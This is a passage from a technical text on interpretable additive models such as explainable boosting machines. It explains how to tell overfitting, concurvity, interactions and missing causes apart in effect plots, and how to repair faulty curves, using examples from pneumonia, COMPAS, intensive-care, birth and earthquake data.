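Creatinine was an unusually good case to investigate because the hospital had recorded treatments and other researchers had run trials. Most odd details on an effect plot lack such evidence, and many are accidents of sampling or of the fitting program. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues could not tell what caused some of the details in their pneumonia curves. They listed five possible explanations, each of which needs different checks.

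| Explanation | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Count the cases and deaths near the detail, refit on new samples, try another algorithm | Few deaths, or a detail that comes and goes |
| Correlated inputs | Add or drop related inputs and refit | The detail moves to another input's curve |
| Interaction with another input | Fit separate curves for subgroups, or add a pair term | The detail appears in one subgroup only |
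| Something unmeasured | Look for outside records of the suspected cause | The cause changes at the same value |
| A true effect | Fit the model to records from other places and years | The detail returns at the same value |

The last two are hard to separate. If hospitals everywhere treat patients over 85 less aggressively, a jump at that age will appear in every dataset, and only records of treatment can show what causes it.

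### Jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100

The pneumonia age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50 and rises slowly to 66. It then climbs faster, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It has small jumps at 67 and 86 and drops above 100.

The drop is the easiest to dismiss because very few of the patients were 95 or older, and the uncertainty band from 90 to 106 is wide enough to contain a level line. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, though in a footnote they mention people whose genes help them survive into extreme old age. An invented example shows how little such a small group can establish. If 30 training patients were 100 or older and 20% of them died, the standard error of their log-odds would be 1/√(30 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.46, while the whole age curve spans only 0.62. Raising the curve by 0.3 for these patients, to remove a drop of that size,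 would lower the log-likelihood by about ½ × 4.8 × 0.3² = 0.22. A test at the 5% level would reject the level line only if the loss were at least 1.92.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, turn this kind of calculation into a general tool. They look for all the additive models whose loss is below a chosen limit, known as the Rashomon set. Let ω be a list of the heights of every step on every curve. Near the best model, the loss rises like the sides of a bowl, so the set is roughly an ellipsoid:

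(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω_c is the centre and Q describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. A developer can find the model closest to the centre among those whose age curve never falls. If that model lies inside the ellipsoid, the data don't require a drop. The answer depends on the limit, which the developer has to choose.

The jump at 67 is harder to dismiss, because the band is fairly narrow there. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 could change how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they seek care. But the jump comes two years too late to fit that explanation. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, also starts at 65, and if anything it should lower the risk.

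To check a jump, it is better to measure it directly in each refit than to look at the band, because the band shows how much each height varies between refits, not how much the difference between two heights varies. Suppose the heights at 66 and 67 each have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the jump averages 0.06, so the bands overlap. If the two heights tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.9, the jump has a standard deviation of only √(2 × 0.05² × 0.1) = 0.022 and appears in nearly every refit. If they move independently, the jump's standard deviation is 0.071, and about a fifth of the refits show no upward jump.

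Even then, the refits are a rough guide. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual EBM bands as "only heuristically justified". They derive proper confidence intervals for a modified EBM that averages its trees instead of adding them up. But their theory assumes that the true curve has a limited slope, which rules out a real jump. The intervals also narrow with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving their width takes eight times as much data.

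The band is wider at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, and propose training on another sample to see if the jump persists. Resampling the same patients is a weaker test, since an accidental cluster of deaths among 86-year-olds would appear in most of the resamples too. The closest thing to a new sample is the intensive-care data used by Lengerich and colleagues, who describe jumps at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. Those patients had many different illnesses, so this is not a fair replication, but it provides no support for a jump at 67 or 86.

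The 1990s logistic regression would not have shown either jump, because each falls inside one of its age bands, 64 to 68 or 84 to 88.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Caruana and colleagues also fitted a spline model to the pneumonia data. It was smoother and less accurate, so they concluded that the extra detail in the tree-based curves "probably reflects genuine structure". Chang and colleagues later compared models on the same patients and reported an AUC of 0.853 for the EBM, 0.852 for splines and 0.837 for logistic regression. This weakens the earlier argument, because a smooth age curve seems to predict just as well as a jagged one.

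That comparison covered nine additive algorithms on ten datasets, with five random splits of each. The four most relevant here are the EBM, splines, the fused lasso, and a version of XGBoost that is additive because its trees are limited to a single cut. The fused lasso gives every value of an input its own height and penalises differences between neighbouring heights, so its curves are mostly flat with occasional jumps. Averaged over the ten datasets, the AUCs of these four algorithms were between 0.864 and 0.866.

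The most troubling disagreement concerns COMPAS, a dataset about 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models use six inputs to predict reoffending. The spline model shows a strong effect of race, while a "greedy" version of the EBM shows almost none. The fused lasso also shows a strong effect of race, but its curve for length of stay is flat where the splines' curve rises steeply. The AUCs of all these models, and of the ordinary EBM, lie between 0.742 and 0.745, and each varies by at least 0.014 between random splits.

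The ordinary EBM takes the inputs in turn, but the greedy version always picks the input that reduces the error most. It therefore picks strong inputs correlated with race first, and these absorb the effect of race, so the race curve shows little effect. The predictions can still differ by race through the other inputs.

Chang and colleagues then removed race from the ordinary EBM and measured how much the loss changed for each group. It rose by 0.06% for the 3,175 Black defendants and fell by 0.01% for the 2,103 white defendants. Race therefore adds almost nothing to the model's predictions for the two largest groups once it has the other five inputs, and the data cannot determine how tall the race curve should be. The loss rose by 6% for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them.

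The census data in the same study provide firmer evidence about small groups. When a model predicted which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year, removing race from its inputs raised the loss by 0.15% overall and by 5.6% for the 311 Native Americans. Chang and colleagues conclude that developers looking for bias should prefer a model that spreads effects over many inputs. This is sensible, because a flat race curve in a greedy model is no evidence that race doesn't matter. If an EBM shows a tall curve, someone at least has a reason to investigate.

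### Narrow dips in the intensive-care data

Disagreement between algorithms is more informative when the cause of the shape is known. In MIMIC-II, the EBM and the fused lasso both show a dip in risk at the average P/F ratio, which comes from filled-in values. The splines spread the dip over the range from about 300 to 600, and so underestimate the risk of patients in that range. The dip is real as a feature of the data, because two quite different algorithms show it and its cause is known.

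Systolic blood pressure is less clear. The EBM and XGBoost show dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at those values. The dips are missing from the splines and also from the fused lasso, which did capture the shape of the P/F ratio's curve. The lasso's penalty may have flattened the dips because too few patients have such high pressures. The agreement between the EBM and XGBoost is weaker evidence than it seems, because both build their curves from boosted trees and are likely to have the same errors.

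Chang and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this directly:

1. Fit one algorithm, such as splines, to the real data and treat its curves as the truth.
2. Keep the patients' real inputs, but generate new outcomes from that model's predicted risks.
3. Fit every algorithm to the new outcomes and compare its curves with the known truth.

When splines were the ground truth, the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, but the EBM and XGBoost still produced an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The splines may have preserved a real dip in smoothed form, but they could not have reproduced a sharp one. Two of the three supposed treatment effects therefore reappeared at the same pressures in data with no sharp threshold.

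The experiment shows the plot is poor evidence that doctors treat at 175 and 225. It doesn't prove that the original dips are false, since doctors may well treat at those values. It is unclear why the same values came up again. The inputs were unchanged, so gaps or clusters in the recorded pressures may have led the trees to cut in the same places.

### Do the fidelity scores favour trees?

Each algorithm did best when its own kind of curve was the truth, so Chang and colleagues scored them on their worst results. If fⱼ is the fitted curve for input j and gⱼ is the true one, the error is the sum over all patients and inputs of

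|fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − gⱼ(xᵢⱼ)|

They rescaled the errors so that the best algorithm scored 100 and the worst scored 0, repeated this with five different models as the truth, and kept each algorithm's lowest score.

| Dataset | Fused lasso | XGBoost | EBM | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 22.9 | 30.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Customer churn | 20.3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 86.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
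| MIMIC-II | 62.9 | 73.9 | 61.2 | 72.7 |
| MIMIC-III | 65.2 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Pneumonia | 64.4 | 60.2 | 40.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 |

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models, but these scores give that advice little support. The fused lasso, which uses no trees, has the highest average. Of the two tree-based models, only XGBoost has a clear advantage over splines. The EBM's lead over splines comes entirely from the pneumonia data. Splines score higher on four of the six datasets, and without pneumonia they would average 41.4 against the EBM's 37.7.

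The measure is also poor at detecting false jumps, because it adds up errors over all patients. A false jump at a pressure of 225 affects only a handful of people, so it barely changes the total.

The recommendation rests on the sum of each algorithm's ranks on six properties, with a lower total being better. The EBM totals 12.5, XGBoost 13, the fused lasso 17 and splines 22. One property is the ability to detect anomalies, and the tree-based models get credit there for the blood-pressure dips. None of the six penalises an algorithm for finding anomalies that don't exist. The EBM and splines are tied on the two properties that measure fidelity to the data.

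Tree-based models are still a good choice for the search, because someone looking for faults can tolerate a few false alarms, and a spline model would have hidden the P/F dip. But the confirmation should come from a different kind of algorithm, and the fused lasso is a better choice for that than a second tree-based model. Chang and colleagues add that they didn't test small datasets, where smoothing might help more.

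### Inputs that share or trade an effect

The race curves in COMPAS are an example of a general problem with correlated inputs. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain the mathematics. Suppose some function of one input is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ_{j≠i} hⱼ(xⱼ)

Concurvity occurs when a function hᵢ of input i nearly equals the sum of functions hⱼ of the other inputs. Adding Δ·hᵢ to the curve for input i and subtracting Δ·hⱼ from the curve for each other input j then hardly changes the model's predictions, for any number Δ.

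Urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail, and we can assume for simplicity that they always rise together. In one model, both curves climb by 0.5 between healthy and failing kidneys. In another, the creatinine curve climbs by 1.5 and the urea curve falls by 0.5. Both models add 1 to the log-odds of a patient with failing kidneys, but a reader of the second would see high urea lowering the risk and might start looking for a treatment effect. Asthma and the disease count overlap less, and refitting the pneumonia model without the count would show how much of the asthma step depends on it.

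To check for concurvity, a developer should compute the correlations between the inputs' fitted contributions, which are the heights that each case gets from each curve. Correlations between the inputs themselves are not enough to rule it out. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where one input is a normally distributed number Z and the other is its absolute value |Z|. The two inputs have zero correlation, but a model can fit a V-shaped curve to Z, so that both inputs contribute the same thing. When Siems and colleagues trained an additive model made of neural networks on such data, the correlation between the two fitted contributions was 0.92.

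Siems and colleagues also trained 60 such models on California house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other inputs, stayed about the same. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. When they added a penalty for correlated contributions, both effects were small, but prediction error rose by about 10% (from 0.58 to 0.64).

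The penalty makes curves tidier, but it doesn't show which input is responsible. If two inputs are identical, the penalised model keeps one and drops the other, and the random start determines which. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with simulated data in which the outcome depends on an input X₅ that is roughly the square of X₃. A model that uses X₅ has a typical error of 0.528, and one that uses X₃ instead does almost as well, with an error of 0.539. The second model's plot shows an effect of X₃, but X₃ affects the outcome only through X₅. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing several good models to subject experts, who can choose between them.

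An EBM tends to share an effect among nearly interchangeable inputs, while ordinary boosted trees choose one input at every cut. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) argues that this choice depends on tiny numerical differences when the inputs are so alike. An input chosen early can then keep most of the credit. This makes SHAP importance rankings unstable, so this check matters even more for a plot of a black-box model than for a plot of an EBM.

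### Subgroups and interactions

An odd shape may also hold for only some of the patients. In the pneumonia model, the heat map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest adults with cancer, perhaps because they have had it since childhood. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, so the single curve for age describes neither group exactly.

One of the 46 inputs is whether a patient came from a nursing home or their own home, so it would be useful to check the jump at 67 separately in each group. If retirement caused the jump, the jump should be weaker or absent among nursing-home residents. But halving the number of patients makes the standard errors about 40% larger, so a barely visible jump may disappear just because the groups are smaller.

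Zhang and colleagues give an example where an interaction affects the direction of a curve. The true function is

f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

They describe the individual effects as sloping downwards, with an interaction that rises. But the smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the same function can be written as

f = 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|

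Now both individual effects slope upwards. An additive model without a pair term would show these upward slopes, while a model with a pair term could show either version unless the software purifies that term. So a reader should check the heat maps that involve the same input before calling a slope counter-causal.

### How far curves move after retraining

Refitting is only useful as a check if there is some way to measure how much the curves have moved. Côté and Côté propose a measure for any model made of single-input curves and pair terms. If the model has curves fⱼ before retraining and f′ⱼ afterwards, the mean squared shape distance is

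MSS = Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ [f′ⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − fⱼ(xᵢⱼ)]²

with the same kind of sum added for the pair terms. Its square root, the RMSS, is on the scale of the curves. Since the measure is a sum, a developer can split it up to find which inputs or which cases account for the movement.

In their car-insurance tests, the first fit drew on 70% of the data and the second on all of it. These are the results for how often people claim, in the dataset with 163,212 policyholders:

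| Model | Movement of the curves (RMSS) | Average change in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.021 | 1.7% |
| Splines | 0.159 | 3.2% |
| EBM | 0.108 | 6.1% |
| XGBoost | not defined | 7.5% |

The splines' curves moved more than the EBM's, but their predictions changed less. Squaring gives great weight to a few large movements, such as the splines' for the oldest cars. Changes in different curves can also cancel each other out, as they do under concurvity. On another dataset the splines had an RMSS of 4.2, compared with 0.14 for the EBM, but their predictions changed by only 5.3% on average. Someone who compared only the predictions before and after retraining would have missed nearly all of that movement.

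The EBM changed partly because Côté and Côté chose its settings afresh each time. In the larger model, for instance, the maximum number of bins per input rose from 32 to 1,024. Keeping the old settings reduced the RMSS from 0.108 to 0.072, and also keeping the same pair terms reduced it to 0.060. Because a change in the bins can move a jump, it is better to keep both the settings and the pair terms fixed when refitting a model to test whether a jump is real.

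They found that starting the new fit from the old model's predictions stabilises an EBM more effectively. This roughly halved the RMSS in eight of nine comparisons, with little loss of accuracy. It is useful to insurers because customers dislike erratic prices. But a refit meant to check a strange shape should start from scratch, because starting from the old predictions carries any artefact in the old curve over into the new one.

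The insurance results probably understate how much the curves would change in an entirely new sample. The larger training set contained all the cases from the smaller one. The data also had no dates, so the split was random and the comparison could not show the effect of changes over time.

A measure that averages over cases can also miss a detail in a sparse region. Suppose the age curve moved by 0.3 for the 30 hypothetical patients older than 100, 0.3% of the training set. This would add 0.00027 to the MSS, and if nothing else moved, the RMSS would be only 0.016.

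*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the Fréchet distance, which depends on the largest gap instead. If two people walked along the two curves from left to right, each at any pace but never turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest rope that could connect them throughout.

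Researchers refitted an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on larger and larger samples of births to predict preterm preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure before the 37th week of pregnancy. The curve for the mother's body mass index was soon close to its final shape, and its distance from the final curve fell rapidly once the sample passed 2,000 births, only 39 of them with the condition. This is encouraging, but the final curve was fitted to all 153,432 births, including those in the samples, so the distance was bound to reach zero. Comparing curves fitted to two separate halves of the data would be a harder test.

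### Surprises that may be discoveries

So far, a strange shape has usually been a reason for suspicion, but it may sometimes be a real discovery. Bosschieter and colleagues used records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States to model outcomes including shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The most important of the 56 inputs was the baby's weight, as obstetricians would expect. The next was the mother's height, with shorter women at higher risk. Doctors don't usually count height as a major risk factor.

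The finding holds up fairly well against the checks. With 2,794 cases, the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier version of the study, *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2022), used a different set of inputs, and height ranked third. The trend also has a plausible mechanism, since taller women may have wider pelvic openings. Bosschieter and colleagues caution that height is also related to social background. The later model includes type of insurance and an index of neighbourhood hardship, which should remove some of that influence but probably not all. Measuring women's pelvises, which Bosschieter and colleagues proposed in 2022, would test the mechanism directly.

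Both studies kept some hospitals out of training and tested the models on them, which is better than a random split. The EBM's AUC for shoulder dystocia was 0.744 on these hospitals. This shows that the predictions carry over to other hospitals, but it doesn't test the height curve separately. A stronger check would be to fit a new model to the held-out hospitals and see whether its height curve has the same slope.

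Another surprise was that the risk in log-odds rose in almost a straight line for babies between 3,250 and 4,250 grams, with no threshold at which the danger began. Logistic regression, which can only fit straight lines, had an AUC of 0.742, almost the same as the EBM's, as one would expect if the most important curve is close to straight.

Other rankings were less stable. For preterm preeclampsia, the number of previous stillbirths was the second most important input in 2022 and the sixth in 2023. For severe complications in the mother, race was not among the main factors in the earlier model, but it came fifth in the later one, which left out the duration of labour and other facts that doctors learn only late. The set of births had changed too, so the different inputs may not fully explain the change in rank. But the 2022 study notes that correlated factors, such as access to care, often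 capture the effects of race.

The 2022 study also attributes the jumps in its curves, including those for the baby's weight, to doctors intervening at clinical cut-offs. This is doubtful for weight, because the model used the actual weight, which nobody knows until the baby is born. Doctors could act only on an estimate made during pregnancy, and errors in the estimates would blur any cut-off into a gradual change. A sharp jump at an exact birthweight is more likely to come from the model's trees, or from the averages that both studies filled in for missing values.

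## Correcting the data or the model

Once the checks point to a fault, the developer has to decide what to change. Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises editing the graphs, cleaning the data or getting new data. In practice there are five main options:

- *Recode the data and refit.* This suits faults that began with how someone entered or filled in values. It removes the cause, but the developer has to know which values are wrong.
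- *Delete a term.* This is quick and easy to explain, and it suits an input whose whole effect is suspect.
- *Redraw part of a curve.* This keeps the stretches that experts trust and leaves the other curves alone.
- *Impose a rising or falling shape during fitting.* This suits an effect whose direction is certain but whose size is not.
- *Restrict where people may use the model.* This makes sense when nobody has the data to say what the right prediction would be. A hospital could use the unedited pneumonia model for other patients, for example, while leaving asthmatics to the doctors.

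### Why deleting an input can hide the fault

Removing the asthma column and refitting looks like the obvious way to stop a model from treating asthma as protective. But other inputs carry some of the same information. Wheezing, for example, is one of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data. Let a be the effect of asthma and b the effect of wheezing in a model that has both. Without the asthma column, the effect of wheezing becomes roughly

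b′ = b + a · [P(asthma | wheezing) − P(asthma | no wheezing)]

The formula is exact for a straight-line regression on these two inputs and approximate for log-odds. Suppose that 40% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of patients who don't wheeze. With a = −0.22, the effect of wheezing falls by 0.22 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.077. A wheezing patient with asthma still gets part of the old reduction in predicted risk, and a wheezing patient without asthma now gets a reduction too. Removing asthma from the model also removes the graph that would have revealed the problem. Caruana therefore tells developers to keep problematic inputs in the model during training and remove their effects afterwards.

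Setting the asthma term to zero without refitting leaves b unchanged, so the wheezing term doesn't absorb any of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues point out that centring makes this possible. Removing a graph that averages zero doesn't change the average log-odds, though it may shift the average probability slightly.

Zeroing the asthma term may not remove all of its effect. An EBM shares an effect among overlapping inputs, so the wheezing curve may contain some of the reduction in predicted risk that comes from asthma. Any heat map that pairs asthma with another input also stays in place. Caruana calls an edit "cheating" if it only moves an effect from one term to another, so an editor should also check the related curves and heat maps.

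### Three repairs to hospital models

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues, working with a physician, set the asthma term to zero in a model of the pneumonia data. If 10% of the patients have asthma, the centred graph is at +0.022 for "no" and −0.198 for "yes". After the edit, a patient whose predicted risk was 10% without asthma and 8.2% with it would have a predicted risk of 9.8% either way.

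Wang and colleagues call zeroing the asthma term a conservative edit, because asthma arguably ought to raise the risk. The edit may be far too small. In the earlier hypothetical example, 8% of asthmatics die under existing care and 25% would die at home, so their log-odds should rise by 1.34, but zeroing the term adds only about 0.2. An expert could instead redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but the records can't show by how much, since they include no asthmatics treated at home.

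A neural network has no asthma term to set to zero. One repair that Caruana and colleagues mention is to relabel every asthmatic in the data as a death, which they admit confuses care with dying. Training without the asthmatics seems better, because the network then can't learn from their low death rate that wheezing lowers risk. If the software also enters "no" for asthma when it scores new patients, the network treats an asthmatic like anyone else with the same findings.

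Chen and colleagues edited the heart-rate curve directly. Between 38 and 125, where the data had no rates, they lowered the score from +0.22 to about −0.04, the model's score at zero, because normal rates had been recorded as zeros. They made this part of the curve flat because the records don't show how the true rates were distributed. They expect that refitting the model with rates spread evenly across the gap would give a similar curve, but editing avoids the risk that refitting introduces new problems. Caruana and colleagues were less sure that anyone could say what risk the model should predict in that range.

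The repair is reasonable for a pulse of 80 but crude near the edges of the gap. A patient with a pulse of 124 is probably at more risk than one with a pulse of 70, yet both now get −0.04, and the curve jumps at 125. The test patients can't show whether the repair is accurate, because none has a rate in the gap, so the edit changes none of their predictions. Checking it would require records from a hospital that writes down normal rates.

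Redrawing the curve for the P/F ratio, a measure of blood oxygen, cannot fix its dip at 323.6. Missing values were filled in with this average, so the curve has the same height for patients who were never measured and patients whose real reading was 323.6. Suppose 600 unmeasured patients have a 6% risk of death, and 5 patients with a real reading of 323.6 have a 12% risk. The best single prediction for all 605 is 6.05%, about half the true risk for the five. Raising the curve to 12% would correct the predictions for those five but double the predicted risk for the other 600.

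Chen and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the data, giving the blanks a code such as −1, and refitting. The unmeasured patients then get their own height on the graph. If nobody recorded which values were blank, the repeated value 323.6 should identify nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues also write that edits barely change accuracy because they affect few patients, such as those near a filled-in average. For this input, however, an edit at the average would affect many patients, since 60% of them are there.

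### Shallow groundwater in Christchurch

The Christchurch earthquake model is a good case for studying what a model loses when it is edited, because Hsiao and colleagues repaired it and published the results from before and after. Their data cover 7,291 sites. Images taken from above showed that the ground had moved sideways by more than 0.3 metres at 3,055 of them (42%). The model's five inputs are groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. With so few inputs, the EBM could include all ten possible pairs.

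The groundwater curve shows that the model lowers the predicted risk when the water table is less than 0.7 metres below the surface. It should raise the risk, because shallower groundwater soaks a thicker layer of the soil that can liquefy. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the error to imbalanced training data, since only 2 of the 21 training sites in that range had spread.

But a small sample isn't enough to explain a result this lopsided. If the sites were independent and each had the overall 42% chance of spreading, the probability of two or fewer would be

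Σₖ₌₀² C(21, k) · 0.42ᵏ · 0.58²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0014

or about 0.14%. The heat map for groundwater and shaking has a similar fault. It lowers the risk where water lies less than 1.2 metres down and shaking exceeds 0.51 g (just over half the acceleration of gravity). Of the 35 training sites there, 2 had spread, which on the same assumptions would happen about twice in a million times.

The sites are probably not independent, however. Neighbouring sites tend to share the same soil, water level and shaking. If the 21 sites fell into four neighbourhoods, each of which either spread or held as a whole, the chance that all four held would be 0.58⁴, or 11%, so that result would not be surprising. Plotting the 21 sites on a map would show whether they are clustered.

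Hsiao and colleagues suspect a missing input, such as soil type. If the sites with shallow water happen to lie on soil that doesn't liquefy, the curve predicts correctly for those sites but is wrong about groundwater in general. The asthma pattern is similar, with medical care as the missing input. But engineers can measure soil type, unlike the risk to asthmatics at home, so adding it to the data would fix the problem more directly than editing the curve.

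Hsiao and colleagues edited the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river, because physics gives the direction of each effect and all three matter to the model. They left slope alone because it had little influence, and elevation because it probably stands in for something else. The procedure had four steps:

1. Read off the height of the curve at 100 evenly spaced points.
2. Discard by hand the points that contradict physics. For groundwater, these were the points below 0.7 metres and between 1.0 and 1.5 metres.
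3. Fit an S-shaped curve, f(x) = c / (1 + exp(−a(x − b))) + d, to the remaining points. Such a curve only ever rises or only ever falls, and it levels off at both ends.
4. For each pair of edited inputs, add the two new curves together and rescale the sum to the range of the old heat map. Replace a cell of the old map only if it differs from the new one by more than 40% of that range.

The S-shape did not fit distance to the river, where the score drops sharply beyond about 0.1 kilometres. Hsiao and colleagues drew a step by hand instead, reasoning that soil can slide towards an open riverbank only if one is nearby.

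A drawback of the fourth step is that the edited model counts part of each effect twice in the replaced cells. This happens because a sum of two separate curves contains no interaction, and the model already includes both curves. About 12% of the cells changed in the map for groundwater and shaking.

| Result on the test sites | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
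| Precision (share of predicted spreads that happened) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall (share of actual spreads that the model predicted) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The abstract reports a 4 to 5% loss in accuracy, which is correct but makes the result look better than it is. Precision fell by 0.10 and AUC by 0.08, twice the gap between the original EBM and XGBoost. Most of the loss came from false alarms, which rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites.

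### What a loss on flawed data means

Correcting the asthma term should lower test accuracy, since the test patients show the same pattern. But a mistaken edit lowers accuracy too, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate whether an edit is correct.

In Christchurch, the edit corrected 56 predictions and spoiled 109. If the split was random, the test set should contain only about five sites with groundwater above 0.7 metres and seven or eight in the faulty part of the heat map. That would put at least 90 or so of the spoiled predictions outside the two regions that Hsiao and colleagues used to illustrate the problem. Many probably come from the new curve for shaking. The original curve turned strongly negative above 0.51 g, which is also physically backwards, but it evidently helped predict what happened in this earthquake.

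Site 2639, for example, is 90 metres from a river, the shaking there reached 0.52 g, and the ground did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, largely because the heat map for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7. In the edited model, the same heat map contributes +3.2. This change multiplies the predicted odds of spreading by about a thousand, and the prediction is wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong physical reason and that the edited model's reasoning deserves more trust.

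That is a fair argument for a model meant for other places, but the study doesn't test it. The original model is better for predicting which parts of Christchurch would spread in a similar earthquake, because the edited model's extra false alarms are errors there. The edited model might well do better in a city with different soil, and data from another earthquake could show whether it does. Holding out whole neighbourhoods of Christchurch would also be a fairer test than a random split, which lets the original model benefit from quirks it learned at nearby sites.

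### GAM Changer

Hsiao and colleagues edited their model with code, which many doctors can't write. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a free tool that displays a model's curves in a web browser. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, draw a straight line across it, level it with its neighbours, set it to zero, or make it rise or fall throughout.

To make a stretch rise, the tool uses isotonic regression. If the old heights are fₖ and nₖ patients fall in each range, it finds the new heights gₖ that minimise

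Σₖ nₖ (gₖ − fₖ)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …

Suppose three neighbouring ranges have heights of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.25 and contain 100, 50 and 100 patients. The last two are in the wrong order, so both get their weighted average, 0.30, and the first stays at 0.10.

Isotonic regression can be better than a straight line for correcting a curve. A physician used the tool on a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children. Its curve for breathing rate wobbled as it rose. A straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. Isotonic regression removed the wobbles and kept the plateau.

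The tool has several safeguards. It recalculates accuracy after every edit, for all patients, for those in the selected range, or for a group such as women. It lists the other inputs on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. It also keeps a history of edits with the user's reasons, lets the user undo any edit, and requires the user to review and confirm all edits before saving.

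When the team raised the pneumonia curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients, overall accuracy on the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool fell by only 0.0004. But the edit affected only 28 patients, and it changed the prediction for 2 of them from survival, which was correct, to death. The tool also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women. These checks used patients from the training data, which the model had already been fitted to, so even a good edit would tend to look slightly harmful.

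Some of the edits express a preference instead of medical knowledge. Many very low blood pressure readings are probably errors, but the physician raised the sepsis model's score for them because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that they would have the opposite preference for prostate cancer screening. A hospital could get a similar result by sounding the alarm at a lower predicted risk, without making the predictions less accurate.

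### Imposing a shape during fitting

A developer can also rule out the wrong shape from the start. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, describe an additive model built from pieces of cubic curves, with a choice of constraints for each input. The program fits it in small steps, as with an EBM, but accepts a step only if the curve still has the required direction. For an input that must raise the prediction, the condition is

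(current slope) + (slope of the new piece) ≥ 0

at every value. (The inequality printed in the paper seems to have lost a minus sign.) The program can also make a curve smooth, or require it to bend only one way.

Salvadé and Hillel argue that this is better than changing a curve afterwards, because the program can look for the best model that obeys the constraints. They tested it on 81,086 trips in London, predicting whether people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. The model had to treat a mode as less attractive when the journey was longer or more expensive. The prediction loss rose from 0.6734 with no constraints to 0.6792 when they constrained only the direction of the curves. It fell to 0.6757 when they also constrained how the curves bend, which is about 0.3% higher than with no constraints.

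Fitting under a constraint works well when the unwanted shape is noise, but it has the same problem as deleting an input when the shape is a strong pattern in the data. If the constraint prevents asthma from lowering the predicted risk, the program will probably set the asthma term to zero, and part of the reduction will then shift to the wheezing term. Caruana warns of a similar problem in models with pair terms, where smoothing a single curve moves its details into the heat maps unless those are constrained too. So constraints during fitting are better for removing accidental bumps, while editing the model afterwards is safer for a pattern like asthma.

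### Can experts write in their own errors?

Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers repay their loans. All seven enjoyed the tool, but one worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want" instead of letting the model learn from the data. Another felt it was more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected trends.

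The study partly supports the worry. The model gave borrowers with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one because other inputs already covered inexperience and the other because having no debt shouldn't count against people. A third kept the trend, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. The data also surprised Salvadé and Hillel. They expected each extra minute of travel to matter less on long trips than on short ones, but the data contradicted this for buses and trains. They reversed the constraint, which would otherwise have built their mistake into the model.

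The best reply is that developers already edit models in less visible ways. Most of the seven changed the inputs, and one dropped inputs whose curves looked wrong, which can shift the effect to other inputs. Retraining until the curves look right relies on the same expectations as editing, but leaves no record of them. Some developers also have no choice, because American lenders must explain a refusal to the applicant, and a curve that runs the wrong way is hard to explain. Leaving the asthma term unchanged would also be a decision, and it would be dangerous.

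Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't stop someone from deliberately adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions, and they call for guidelines and research on auditing. They also planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, which would be a much better test than measuring its accuracy on old records. In the meantime, a team could ask a second expert to edit the original curve without seeing the first expert's version. Where the two versions differ, the team should look for more data before choosing one.

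## What single-input plots miss in large models

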